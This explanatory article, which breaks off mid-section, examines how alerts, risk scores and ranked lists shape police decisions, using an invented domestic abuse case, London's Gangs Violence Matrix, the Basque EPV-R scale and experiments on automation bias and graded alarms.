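# How risk scores and ranked lists change police officers' decisions

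## What officers are shown: single alerts, risk scores and ranked lists

Police forces hold records on people, vehicles, addresses and past incidents, and for decades officers had to search them for information. Since the late 2000s, many forces have bought or built software that analyses these records automatically. Some programs alert officers when a particular event occurs. Others combine many records into scores meant to show how dangerous people, cases or places are, rank them by score, and suggest a grade or action. Officers still decide whom to stop, arrest, protect or leave alone, but they now see the score first. Criminologists, psychologists and lawyers have studied how this affects officers' decisions.

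### One case on five screens

An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. Late on a Friday, a neighbour reports shouting from a flat. Hale, the man who lives there, has driven off by the time a patrol arrives. His partner tells the officers that he threatened her. The force's records on Hale contain two earlier domestic call-outs, an assault conviction from four years ago and a warrant for missing a court date.

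Hale's number plate is on a list of wanted vehicles because of the warrant. At 11.40 a roadside camera reads the plate, and a notice goes to the dispatcher and the nearest patrol car. This is an **alert**, a notice sent when one signal crosses a set threshold. Here the threshold is simply a match between the plate and the list. The dispatcher decides whether to send a car, and the patrol officers decide whether to stop Hale. They aren't told whether he matters more than the other eleven drivers whose plates matched that evening.

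Another program combines the call-outs, the conviction, the warrant and the new report into one number, 74 out of 100, called a **composite risk score**. The force divides the scale into bands at 40 and 70, so a score of 74 falls in the red band, marked "high". This band is the **risk level**. The supervisor who reviews the night's domestic incidents sees the band first and uses it to decide what protection Hale's partner gets before morning. A score of 69, from almost the same record, would have put Hale in the amber band.

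On Monday the program sorts 3,000 domestic abuse suspects by score, and Hale comes twelfth. The unit has enough staff to deal with twenty suspects, so its **ranked list** stops there. Detectives use the list to choose whose warrant to serve first. Offender managers, the officers who keep track of known offenders living in the community, use it to choose whom to visit. Hale's place depends on other suspects' scores, so if ten people with higher scores are added overnight, he drops off the list even though his own score is still 74.

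The supervisor's screen may also show a **recommendation**, which is an action or grade that the system proposes. For Hale, the recommendation is "grade high, refer to multi-agency conference". At this conference, police, council and health staff plan how to protect a victim. The supervisor can accept the recommendation or decide differently, which is called an **override**.

Real systems mix these forms. In *Big Data Surveillance*, based on two and a half years of fieldwork in the Los Angeles Police Department, Brayne (2017) distinguished query-based systems, which officers have to search, from alert-based ones, which notify officers unasked. One pilot project there combined alerts with scores. Software compared cases from different cities on weapon, motive and method, and notified detectives when the similarity passed a set "merit score". Hampshire and Thames Valley Police have described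 a recommendation much like the one in Hale's case, from a domestic abuse tool, DARAT, that was then still in development. They planned to show the tool's grade of standard, medium or high to the supervising officer when that officer decides the risk level.

The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment for VAWG 100 project* (2023) gives the clearest account of a ranked list at full scale. It covers V100, a London scheme against violence towards women and girls. Every month a program ranks about 35,000 suspects by the seriousness of what victims and witnesses have alleged against them over the past year. The team that hands out cases sees only the top hundred names. Officers check how each new name got onto the list, local intelligence teams write a profile, and a meeting picks the tactics and the unit. The meeting assigns about fifteen suspects on average. The force states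 that the scoring uses no AI, and the program only adds up numbers.

*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) found that different ranks wanted different things from such a list. It drew on interviews with seven members of an English force that scores everyone in its database who is a suspect or has a conviction. Detectives and the tasking unit used the scores to decide whom to arrest first, so a man wanted for shoplifting could rise to the top because of the rest of his record. A chief inspector filtered the list for people about to leave custody, and offender managers looked for people who were moving up it. A neighbourhood sergeant gave equal weight to community concerns about public disorder, which meant watching people involved in drugs and regular low-level offending who might not score high enough to stand out. The interviewees were among the software's keenest users, and a manager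 had chosen them for the researcher, so their colleagues may well use it less.

### Why forces moved from alerts to scores

Single alerts are not ranked, so ten license plate matches look alike on the screen, and every new camera or watch list produces more of them. Brayne found that detectives in Los Angeles could ask for a message each time a court issued a warrant inside an area they had drawn on a map, or each time a report included a particular type of shop, type of crime and rough description of a man. Someone then has to decide which message to deal with first, and scores can be used to put them in order.

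Forces that move from single alerts to risk scores and ranked lists usually say they have too many incidents and suspects for their staff. They seldom mention a flood of alerts, though that too is a reason to rank cases. The London assessment puts the number of people named each year in offences against women and girls at roughly one for every officer in the force. In California, a change in the law made local agencies responsible for supervising many released prisoners, about 500 more people each month in Los Angeles County, and the agencies needed a way to sort them. The English force that Marciniak studied had its budget cut after 2010, and an offender manager there said, "We can't keep an eye on everyone arrested for burglary or robbery".

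Scoring is also meant to make officers' decisions more consistent. Most British forces have graded domestic abuse with a questionnaire called DASH, which officers fill in with the victim before choosing a risk level. *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, a study of forces in England and Wales, found so much variation between officers that it called the outcome a "lottery" for victims. Some forces had tried to reduce the variation by treating fourteen "yes" answers as a threshold, despite guidance that the form has no cut-off score, and some officers then hesitated to grade a case as high risk when it had fewer than fourteen. A practitioner's blog, routineactivity, argues for scoring in general on the grounds that people can inspect, challenge and change a formula, but can hardly do that with judgements made separately by many people. This is a good argument, but it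 assumes that somebody does inspect the formula. If a rule is bad, applying it consistently harms everyone it affects in the same way.

Police also have self-protective reasons to use scores. A chief inspector told Marciniak about the fear that something terrible would happen after the software had shown a high risk and nobody had looked. Once a score exists, officers need a reason to ignore it, and colleagues can ask for that reason afterwards. An officer in Los Angeles said the points system had a legal motive, because federal rules restrict whom police may target and the division did not want to appear to be keeping a list of gang associates.

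Police kept using alerts after they adopted risk scores, and many officers now work with both. Brayne saw automated alerts spread through the Los Angeles department in the same years as the points system. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing*, a review of research on mental health crises, reports that police still adopt alerts for some of the same reasons they adopt scores, including risk assessment and cost.

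### Ways of getting it wrong

**Automation bias** means relying on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a supervisor might grade Hale high without opening the case file, which makes plain that the assault conviction in his score belongs to another man of the same name. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system did not flag. For example, an officer might treat an incident as minor because a man with no record scores 12 and the screen is green, even though the man's partner describes being strangled.

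Marciniak's interviewees described cases in which the software overestimated and underestimated risk. One woman appeared on the force's most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than twenty other people, in a murder inquiry. They never charged her, but the arrest had raised her score. The chief inspector did not recognise her name, checked the records and removed her from the list. Another woman received threats, found dead animals left for her and was then stabbed. The software gave little sign of the danger because events moved fast and there was no earlier offending for it to count.

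Distrusting a program can also lead to mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) contrasts automation bias, which leads people to comply too much, with algorithm aversion, which leads them to comply too little because they prefer human judgement even where the evidence favours the program. **Over-reliance** is accepting advice that is wrong, and **under-reliance** is rejecting advice that is right. The studies the paper reviewed found more over-reliance where tasks are complex and time is short, conditions much like those of a supervisor grading incidents at the end of a night shift. People who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias.

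**Selective adherence** means following advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it when it does not. A supervisor who thinks of one housing estate as violent might accept every "high" grade from that estate but override the same grade for a solicitor across town. This is harder to see from outside, because the supervisor's overall acceptance rate could look sensible even if they overestimated risk on the estate and underestimated it elsewhere.

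Knowing how often officers agree with a system is therefore of little use without also knowing how often the system is right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 domestic incidents lead to serious violence within a year, a **base rate** of 5 per cent, and that the software flags 100 incidents, including 30 of those 50. Its **precision**, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 30 per cent. Its **sensitivity**, the share of true cases that it flags, is 60 per cent. If an officer accepts every flag, 70 of them will be false alarms, but rejecting them all would mean dismissing 30 cases that lead to serious violence. A flagged case is still six times as likely as the average case to lead to serious violence, so some deference is reasonable. How much depends on how badly a false alarm harms the person flagged and how badly a miss harms the victim.

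### The Gangs Violence Matrix

London's best-known list, the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix, began with a political demand. In 2011 police shot dead a man named Mark Duggan, riots followed across England, and the government blamed gangs and declared war on them. The Matrix was running by early 2012. Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* points out that no later review confirmed that gangs had organised the riots.

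Officers could add someone they had identified as a gang member to the Metropolitan Police's Matrix if reliable intelligence from more than one source, such as the police and a partner agency, supported this. The program then scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offences and on police intelligence, for instance about access to weapons, and placed them in a red, amber or green band. The bands covered likely victims as well as likely offenders. Each local command kept its own matrix, and the force merged them into one for the whole city. The force said it also shared information from the Matrix with councils, probation, youth offending teams, and health and education services, so a grade made for police use could reach people who decide about housing or schooling.

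The Matrix's weak point was how people got onto it. The program scored only people whom somebody had already called gang members, so equally violent people without that label went unscored. In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, served an enforcement notice for breaches of data protection principles. A review by the mayor's office followed in December.

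The force defended the Matrix with figures from that review, which it took as evidence that the Matrix reduced risk. Among 7,000 people, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before the people were added to the list, fell sharply while they were on it and kept falling, more slowly, after they left. This is weak evidence without a comparison group. People are added to such a list when their record is at its worst, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Some of them will also have been in prison.

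The Metropolitan Police eventually dropped the Matrix because of concerns about race. Research by the mayor's office in October 2022 found that young Black men were over-represented on it compared with both recorded offenders and recorded victims, and could not rule out ethnicity as a cause. Campaigners had gone to court earlier that year, and in November the force announced a settlement with the civil liberties group Liberty in *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022). The force had planned to redesign the Matrix, but it stopped using it altogether on 13 February 2024 and committed to destroying the data a year later.

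### Scoring in 2026

In London, the Violence Harm Assessment has replaced the Matrix as the tool for identifying the most violent people. The program scores people on crime reports of knife crime, gun crime, aggravated burglary and homicide, and officers can add intelligence. A crime report loses a third of its score after every twelve months. The Metropolitan Police do not share the list itself outside the force. On 3 July 2026 the list held 1,632 people, 371 of them in prison, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026). Since early March, 770 people had been added and 710 removed.

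The racial imbalance remained after the gang label was dropped. Officers had recorded 62 per cent of those 1,632 people as Black. Two critics of the Matrix, Ffrench and Whitfield, grant that the new tool is more systematic but call it racially discriminatory, citing a figure of 67 per cent from May 2024. The published figures are not enough to test that claim, because they give the list's racial make-up without comparing it with that of recorded offenders and victims, the comparison that counted against the Matrix.

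Local officers seem to rarely challenge the list. By May 2024, when it held a little over 1,400 names, local commands had asked for five to be removed, and the Metropolitan Police removed all five. There may have been so few requests because the names were right or because nobody was checking them, and the number of requests alone is not enough to tell which.

The London tools add up the harm in past reports, as does V100, which was still leading to charges in March 2025, when The Independent reported on it. Other tools forecast what a person will do next. The English force in Marciniak's study had used a statistical model of reoffending continuously since 2016, and in Spain the VioGén system grades the risk of repeated partner violence. Person-based tools are often discontinued, however. Of five well-known ones that Marciniak named, in Chicago, Durham, London, Los Angeles and New Orleans,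 only London's Matrix was still running in 2022.

The third family consists of forecasts of where crime will occur. In Los Angeles, patrol officers received these as printed maps marked with boxes 500 feet square, where they were to spend their spare time. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, an overview from July 2026, treats such forecasts as an extension of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where crime clusters, and finds their results mixed. Predictive policing also increasingly uses data from outside police files. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* pages relayed a report that US Border Patrol units were analysing people's financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then pulled drivers over.

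## How separate records become one score and a place on a list

Before a program can score anyone, its designers have to decide what it should predict. Most tools for predicting partner violence define it so broadly that a loud argument can count, according to *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events* (2019). That gives designers plenty of cases to learn from, but what predicts an argument may not predict an assault that injures someone. A definition limited to injuries and killings is closer to what police want to prevent, but it leaves so few cases that designers can hardly tell which facts predict serious violence.

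The inputs are usually whatever the force already records. In 2019, patrol officers in Greensboro, North Carolina, tried out a ranked list of people with outstanding warrants. Taniguchi, Aagaard and colleagues (2023), in *A field-experiment testing the impact of a warrant service prioritization strategy*, built its score from six totals: a person's charges and convictions, counted separately, for misdemeanours (lesser offences), felonies (serious ones) and violent crimes. They tried totals for periods ranging from the last six months to a person's whole history. The whole history gave the most accurate predictions, so an old conviction adds as much to a total as a recent one.

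Cambridgeshire Constabulary, in the east of England, scores suspects by adding up only their offences from the last three months, weighted by seriousness, according to the College of Policing's *Cambridge Crime Harm Index objective risk suspect management process* (2025). The short window picks out people who are offending now, but a man with a long record of violence scores nothing if he has no offences in those three months.

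The designers also have to decide how much each input counts. The Greensboro team had a program calculate this with a method called gradient boosting, using 341,950 warrants from 2013 to 2016 and the arrests that followed. The program builds a small decision tree that splits people by, say, their number of violent charges. It then builds another tree to correct the first tree's errors, and repeats this many times. Together the trees give each person a probability of arrest for a violent crime.

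Training needs a lot of examples. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a review of such models, rated 82 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent outcomes for each input, so they may have learned chance patterns in their own data that won't recur elsewhere. The Greensboro model, with six inputs and a third of a million warrants, is much less prone to that problem.

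### Twenty questions and 48 points

Many police scores involve no training at all. When a woman in the Basque Country, in northern Spain, reports her partner for violence, officers of the regional police, the Ertzaintza, fill in a questionnaire called the EPV-R. The initials stand for the revised version of a Spanish scale for predicting severe partner violence. It has 20 yes-or-no questions, and the score is a weighted sum:

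S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each x is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and each w is the number of points for that question. In *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja*, Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues (2010) gave eleven questions three points each, six questions two points and three questions one point, so the maximum score is 33 + 12 + 3 = 48.

Suppose an officer filled in this form for Hale, the man who drove off after threatening his partner. A serious threat in the past month adds three points. His old assault conviction adds three more, because the form includes a question about violence towards other people. If his partner describes him as intensely jealous, he gets another three, for a total of nine, which is the top of the lowest band. If the couple have just separated, he gets one more point and moves up a band.

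The team set the points using 450 completed forms from 2008. They calculated how strongly each answer correlated with the total of the other answers, and gave three points to the questions with the highest correlations. The points therefore reflect how closely each answer tracked the rest of the form, not what happened to the women afterwards. Some questions got different points despite nearly equal correlations. Threats with weapons or dangerous objects, with a correlation of 0.272, got three points, while physical violence likely to cause injury, with 0.266, got two.

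One of the 20 questions asks whether either partner is of foreign origin, and a yes adds a point. Its correlation with the other questions was zero, but the team kept all 20 because they thought the set made psychological sense. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that a chief inspector said the question refers to people from a non-Western culture, so a French person would not count. Officers seem to have no list of which countries count.

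The questions do have some connection with severity, because the developers originally chose them by comparing 812 men whose reported violence was less serious with 269 who had killed or tried to kill a partner, used a weapon or caused injuries. But this comparison sorted men by what they had already done, and questions that help identify past severe violence may be less good at predicting it in future.

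The team had to leave out 1,412 other forms because officers had skipped questions, and the revised scale includes tables that adjust the score for missing answers. Suppose an officer answers only six of the eleven questions worth three points each, the minimum allowed. If three of those answers are yes and every other answer on the form is no, the form scores nine points. The table raises the score to 18 to allow for the five blanks. A score of 18 is enough for the Ertzaintza's second-highest level, even though half of it comes from questions that nobody answered.

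Officers also disagree with one another. When two officers independently scored the same 72 cases, their totals had a correlation of 0.73, which the team considered acceptable. Two officers could still put the same woman in different bands, especially since their judgement of whether a man is intensely jealous adds either zero or three points.

### Three alerts from one record

Adding up points works well when each input brings new information. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases will end in serious harm, and a police force has three alerts, each of which flags half of those 20 cases and 10 per cent of the other 980. Suppose too that the alerts are independent within each of these two groups, so knowing that one has gone off doesn't help predict whether the others will.

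The probability that a harmful case triggers none of the three alerts is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so on average at least one alert catches 17.5 of the 20 harmful cases. The probability that a harmless case triggers none is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, which leaves about 266 false alarms. The force can reduce the false alarms by waiting for a second alert, but then it misses half of the harmful cases.

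| What the force acts on | Cases flagged | Harmful cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of three independent alerts | 283 | 17.5 | 6% |
| At least two of them | 37 | 10 | 27% |
| All three | 3.5 | 2.5 | 72% |
| All three, when they come from the same record | 108 | 10 | 9% |

The last row assumes instead that one neighbour's report has been copied into the call log, the intelligence file and the council's case notes, and that each alert uses a different copy. The three alerts therefore go off together or not at all. They catch 10 harmful cases and wrongly flag 98 others, the same result as one alert alone. An officer who sees "three out of three" on the screen will take it for corroboration, and can't tell from it whether the precision is 72 per cent or 9 per cent.

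Counting copies of one record as independent alerts overstates the risk. Before any alert, the odds of serious harm are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alert is five times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones, so each independent alert multiplies the odds by five. Three independent alerts make the odds 125 to 49, a probability of 72 per cent. Three copies of one record should multiply the odds by five only once, giving 5 to 49, a probability of 9 per cent. A weighted sum can make the same error by adding points for every copy.

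Real inputs usually fall between these extremes. If a man holds up a knife and shouts that he will kill his partner, an officer using the EPV-R could reasonably answer yes to serious threats, threats with a weapon, a clear intention to cause serious injury, and the victim's fear of death. One incident, described by one witness, would yield 12 points. It deserves a high score, but the four answers are not four separate pieces of evidence. The team's weighting makes this worse because it gives more points to questions that correlate well with the rest of the form, as questions that tend to get the same answer do.

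The same overlap can lower a score when a victim plays down the danger, because several answers may change to "no" at once. Maialen Mazón told the Ertzaintza she was not in danger both times officers spoke to her, the second time ten days before she was killed, according to the Basque public broadcaster EITB (2026). VioGén, the Spanish state's system, had classed her as high risk.

A trained model can handle overlap better. In Greensboro, one conviction for a violent felony can raise four of the six totals at once: felony charges, felony convictions, violent charges and violent convictions. The model was trained on actual arrests, so it could learn how little the fourth total adds to the other three. This helps only with overlaps that were already in the training data. If two data feeds started copying from each other last month, a model trained on older records could not adjust for it.

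Databases can also do the opposite and wrongly split one person into several. The Greensboro system linked warrants to the same person only if the name and address matched, so a typing error or a change of address could create a second entry. Cambridgeshire's crime database listed someone wanted for five crimes as five suspects, and staff had to find these "spree offenders" by hand. Until they did, each entry looked less serious than the five crimes together.

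### What a level or a percentile leaves out

Somebody has to choose where each risk level begins. The first version of the Basque scale gave one point per question, and its developers proposed ten out of 20 as the start of high risk. Using the developers' figures, Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024) found in *Judging the algorithm* that this cut-off caught 129 of the 269 severe cases, or 48 per cent, and wrongly flagged 151 of the 812 less severe ones. A cut-off of 12 would have caught only 29 per cent of the severe cases, with far fewer false alarms. A cut-off of eight classified about 65 per cent of both the severe and the less severe cases correctly.

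The developers called a cut-off of ten a reasonable balance. Valdivia and her co-authors object that a woman can die if a case is missed, so missed cases should count for more than false alarms. They are right, but a cut-off of eight would have raised the number of false alarms from 151 to about 280, and someone would have to deal with those too. They also show that the scale's overall accuracy of 73 per cent is a poor guide, because three-quarters of the cases were less severe and a form that graded every man as less severe would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

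A published reply, *Misconceptions about intimate partner violence risk assessment algorithm in the Basque Country* (2025), points out that these figures come from a pilot version, not the 2010 revision or the system in use since May 2013, so the 52 per cent should not be quoted as the miss rate of today's EPV-R. But the 2010 paper changed the weights and bands without reporting a new miss rate, so it doesn't show that the revision misses fewer cases. Ismael Loinaz, a co-author of the 2010 paper, is now updating the police system with Basque Government funding, according to a symposium notice from UIK, which runs summer courses in the region.

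The risk bands have also changed since the 2010 paper, which proposed three: low up to nine points, moderate from 10 to 23, and high from 24. The Ertzaintza uses four, listed in *Escala de predicción de riesgo en la mujer (EPV-R)*, a presentation by one of its officers (Eguimendia Sagredo, 2019): basic up to nine, moderate from 10 to 17, high from 18 to 23, and special from 24. A man with 20 points, a moderate risk under the paper's bands, is therefore a high risk under the Ertzaintza's. The chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch that officers may raise the level the form produces but never lower it.

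Most women end up in the lowest band. At the end of May 2019 it held 3,398 of the 4,642 women with open cases of gender violence, or 73 per cent. In November 2026 a man under a restraining order killed his former partner in Bilbao. The head of the Basque women's institute said that the Ertzaintza had rated her risk as basic, which means a low probability of new violence, according to EITB's *La mujer asesinada en Bilbao fue calificada por la Ertzaintza de riesgo* (2026).

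One such death can't show whether the scale works. That month 6,917 women had some form of protection from the Ertzaintza, according to Europa Press' *Ertzaintza registra 6.646 delitos de violencia contra la mujer* (2026). If 73 per cent of them, about 5,000 women, were still in the lowest band, a yearly risk of one in 5,000 would mean about one killing a year among them. Police would need to know how often serious violence follows each level, which can't be learned from the level's name.

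Percentiles hide the actual risk even more. The Greensboro software converted each predicted probability into the percentage of all predictions that were lower. Taniguchi and colleagues give the example of a person with a predicted probability of 0.11, or about a one in nine chance of being arrested for a violent crime. If 97 per cent of all predictions are higher, the officer sees a score of 3 on a scale up to 100, which most people would take to mean almost no danger. In a group of mostly peaceful people, the same probability might give a score of 95.

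Percentiles also distort differences. If a tenth of all predictions lie between 0.20 and 0.21, two people at either end of that range will be ten percentile points apart. If everyone's risk halved and the force recalculated the percentiles, every score would stay the same.

Percentiles keep people in the right order, so an officer can use them to choose which of two warrants to serve first. But they don't show whether somebody is dangerous enough to justify sending a second car.

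### Where the list stops

Ranking suspects by score is simple. In Cambridgeshire, staff export the crime records to a spreadsheet, look up each suspect's harm score and sort from highest to lowest. The force targets 40 suspects a week and shows patrol officers 20 names for each of its two districts. A suspect needs a score of at least 1,000 to count as high risk, and where nobody reaches that, officers target spree offenders instead.

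The limit of 40 reflects how many suspects the force can handle, so the forty-first may still be dangerous. The list is also split between districts. If the north has many high-scoring suspects one month, the one ranked twenty-first there may have a higher score than several on the southern slide, but he won't appear on the slide that northern patrols see. The College of Policing page also warns that officers sometimes don't understand why a suspect with only lower-level offences is on the list, and that supervisors may have to explain it.

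Such an explanation needs the components of the score, which often aren't passed on with it. The Basque officer who fills in the EPV-R knows which answers were yes, but the judge who decides on a restraining order, sometimes within an hour, gets the risk grade along with the police report. One judge told Valdivia and her colleagues about repeated failed attempts to find out what a score was based on.

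In one of the judge's cases, a man watched his former partner's home and rang her bell at night, until she and her daughter needed mental health treatment. The form rated the risk as low, but the judge rated it as high. Valdivia and colleagues write that the tool did not cover stalking. That isn't quite right for the revised form, which has a question about recent harassment, but a yes adds only two points and the lowest band goes up to nine. If the judge had had the answers, he could have seen at once why the score was low and given the harassment more weight.

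The score also doesn't show how old or reliable the records are. A Greensboro score of 80 may rest on convictions from decades ago, and it depends on a clerk who looked up each person's criminal history in another database and typed it in by hand. A single number has no margin of error either. An EPV-R score of 18 from six yeses looks the same as one from three yeses and five blanks, although the second could have been anything from nine to 24 if the officer had asked the remaining questions.

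Officers can't easily notice who is missing from a list unless they already know the person. Some officers in Greensboro noticed that the software didn't show outstanding warrants they knew about. The researchers had hidden half of the warrants to create a comparison group, and had left out older ones. The officers didn't know this and began to doubt the whole system.

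## How order, grading and a named recommendation direct attention

A supervisor grading domestic abuse incidents can rely on the file, on what the screen shows, or on both. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide when evidence is uncertain, helps to work out how much weight each should get.

A supervisor who reads a case file forms an impression of how dangerous the case is, which can be treated as a point on a scale. Cases that end in serious violence tend to lie higher on the scale than the rest, but the two groups overlap. Psychologists use d′ ("d prime") for the distance between the groups' averages, in standard deviations. It measures how well the supervisor can tell the groups apart. The **response criterion** is the point on the scale above which the supervisor acts. Lowering it catches more dangerous cases but also produces more false alarms, and d′ stays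 the same.

The best criterion depends on how likely danger was before the supervisor opened the file. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology paper, gives the formula for the case where misses and false alarms are equally bad:

β* = (1 − p) / p and c* = ln β* / d′

Here p is the probability of danger before reading the file, and c* is how far the best criterion is from the midpoint between the two averages. If one error is worse than the other, the supervisor should also multiply β* by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

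Take the earlier example of 1,000 domestic incidents, of which the software flags 100. For a supervisor with a d′ of 1.5, the best criteria are:

| What the screen shows | Chance of serious violence | Best criterion if both errors are equally bad | Best criterion if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no software) | 5% | 1.96 | 0.43 |
| A flag | 30% | 0.56 | −0.97 |
| No flag | 2.2% | 2.52 | 0.99 |

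A supervisor should therefore require less evidence from the file after a flag. The criterion should fall by 1.4 standard deviations, regardless of which error is worse. Lowering it by more or less than this gives the flag too much or too little weight. The calculation assumes that the file and the flag provide separate evidence rather than repeating the same record.

### Alarms with more than two levels

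Designers of alarm systems often set a low threshold to avoid missing hazards, so many alerts are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of student pilots, points out that the share of false alerts is higher when hazards are rare. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false. The student pilots complied less as false alerts became more common, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

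Ignoring such alerts can be rational. If an alert is right less than half the time, missing an emergency is as bad as responding to a false alarm, and people have no other information, ignoring every alert produces fewer errors than acting on every one. But real emergencies then go unanswered too. A graded alarm might help, because people could respond to the most reliable warnings and ignore the rest.

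Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 master's students playing operators in a chemical plant. The students worked out orders by subtracting three-digit numbers while an automatic system checked containers of the finished product for faults. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they couldn't inspect themselves. They lost two points for either kind of wrong decision. One group had only red alerts, another had red and yellow, and a third had red, amber and yellow. All three systems were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave 68 alerts per 100 containers.

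| System | Signal | Precision | Times shown | Times students responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

With the plain alarm, the students responded to just over half of the 68 alerts, which works out at about 35 errors. Acting on every alert would have meant about 39 errors, and ignoring them all about 29. With two alert levels the figure is about 22, and with three about 18.

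But the third level added no useful information. Someone who acted on red alone would have made about 17 errors with either graded system. The students came closer to that figure with three levels because they almost entirely stopped reacting to yellow. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have treated yellow as green, in which case a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold would have worked as well.

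The graded alarms reduced unnecessary repairs but didn't significantly reduce missed faults, which police usually fear more than false alarms. In the system with two alert levels, about 15 of the 29 faults that set off an alert were in the yellow group, which students mostly ignored. Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with the same task. People responded to about 70 per cent of plain alarms. With a graded system they responded to 99 per cent of red alarms and 31 per cent of yellow warnings, or 47 per cent of all alerts. Grading therefore increased the number of alerts that people ignored, but most of the additional ignored alerts were false.

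Wiczorek and Manzey also let some participants check the raw data behind an alert. Checking improved their decisions with both kinds of alarm, but it took time away from the other task only with the plain alarm. Participants did best with a graded alarm they could check, which in a police station would mean a risk level with the file one click away. But in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more demanding, and the graded alarm no longer had an advantage.

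Other experiments have found no benefit. The student pilots did no better with a three-level alert than with a two-level one. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis, people judged uncertain evidence with help from a program that was right 93 per cent of the time. They did better with the program than alone, but much worse than they could have done by combining its answers properly with their own judgement. Graded answers helped them no more than yes-or-no ones. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley changed how the program's answers looked, and that made no difference either.

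One plausible reason the results conflict is that the students in the chemical plant study had only the colour to go on, so they only needed to learn how often each colour was right. The people in the thesis also had to weigh the program's answer against what they could see for themselves, which is harder. A supervisor with a file has to do the same.

### An algorithm's answer beside two faces

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is a similar problem, because people can look at both the faces and a program's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave twelve difficult pairs of faces to volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343 of them. Some volunteers saw no labels. The rest saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that the label came from a computer or from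 another human. Each pair was labelled "same" for half of this group and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

Volunteers accepted 72 per cent of true matches and 25 per cent of false ones when the label was "same". When it was "different", they accepted 66 and 17 per cent. These percentages are enough to separate d′ from the criterion:

d′ = z(true matches accepted) − z(false matches accepted)

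c = −½ [z(true matches accepted) + z(false matches accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations. d′ was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference too small to detect in this study. The criterion was 0.05 with the "same" label, 0.16 without a label and 0.27 with the "different" label. The label changed how much similarity the volunteers required before accepting a match, but they could still tell faces apart about as well as before.

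A shift of 0.22 standard deviations is modest, but the labels should not have caused any shift. Labels from a computer and from a human had the same effect, even though 18 per cent of the volunteers asked about other people distrusted them to identify someone, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about computers. People's stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

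The influence grows when the faces are harder to see, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. The formula for the best criterion, c*, suggests this is sensible, because c* has to move further for the same change in p when d′ is small. A supervisor with two lines of notes should rely on a score more than one with a full statement from the victim, unless the score is based on those same two lines.

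Showing a program's confidence doesn't seem to help people catch its errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used Facenet, a face recognition program that was right on about 93 per cent of their pairs of faces. In one experiment, 75 people saw its answer, "match" or "mismatch", and on half of the trials they also saw a similarity percentage. The percentage improved performance by only 1.13 per cent. Performance was 29.2 per cent lower when the program was wrong than when it was right, and the percentage didn't help people reject the wrong answers, though it made them more certain of their decisions.

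Most of Facenet's errors were close to its cut-off between match and mismatch, so people could have used the percentage to decide which pairs to check more carefully. But Kokje and colleagues hadn't told them where the cut-off was. Police software leaves out the same information when it shows "74, high" without showing that the high band starts at 70.

In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 students did worse when Facenet gave them wrong answers than when they had no help. It made no clear difference to how they handled the program's errors whether they were told it was 95 per cent accurate, told it was 70 per cent accurate, or told nothing. Kokje and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people still used a program's answers after being told to ignore them.

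People also overrule programs that are right. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* reports that people with help from a face recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. They rejected many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its errors, even when the researchers placed those errors only on pairs of faces that more than 89 per cent of people get right unaided.

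### Does the top of the list get more attention?

Fingerprint examiners work with ranked lists every day. A program compares a mark from a crime scene with stored prints, sometimes tens of millions, and returns the most similar ones in order. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), Dror and Wertheim put altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who didn't know they were in an experiment.

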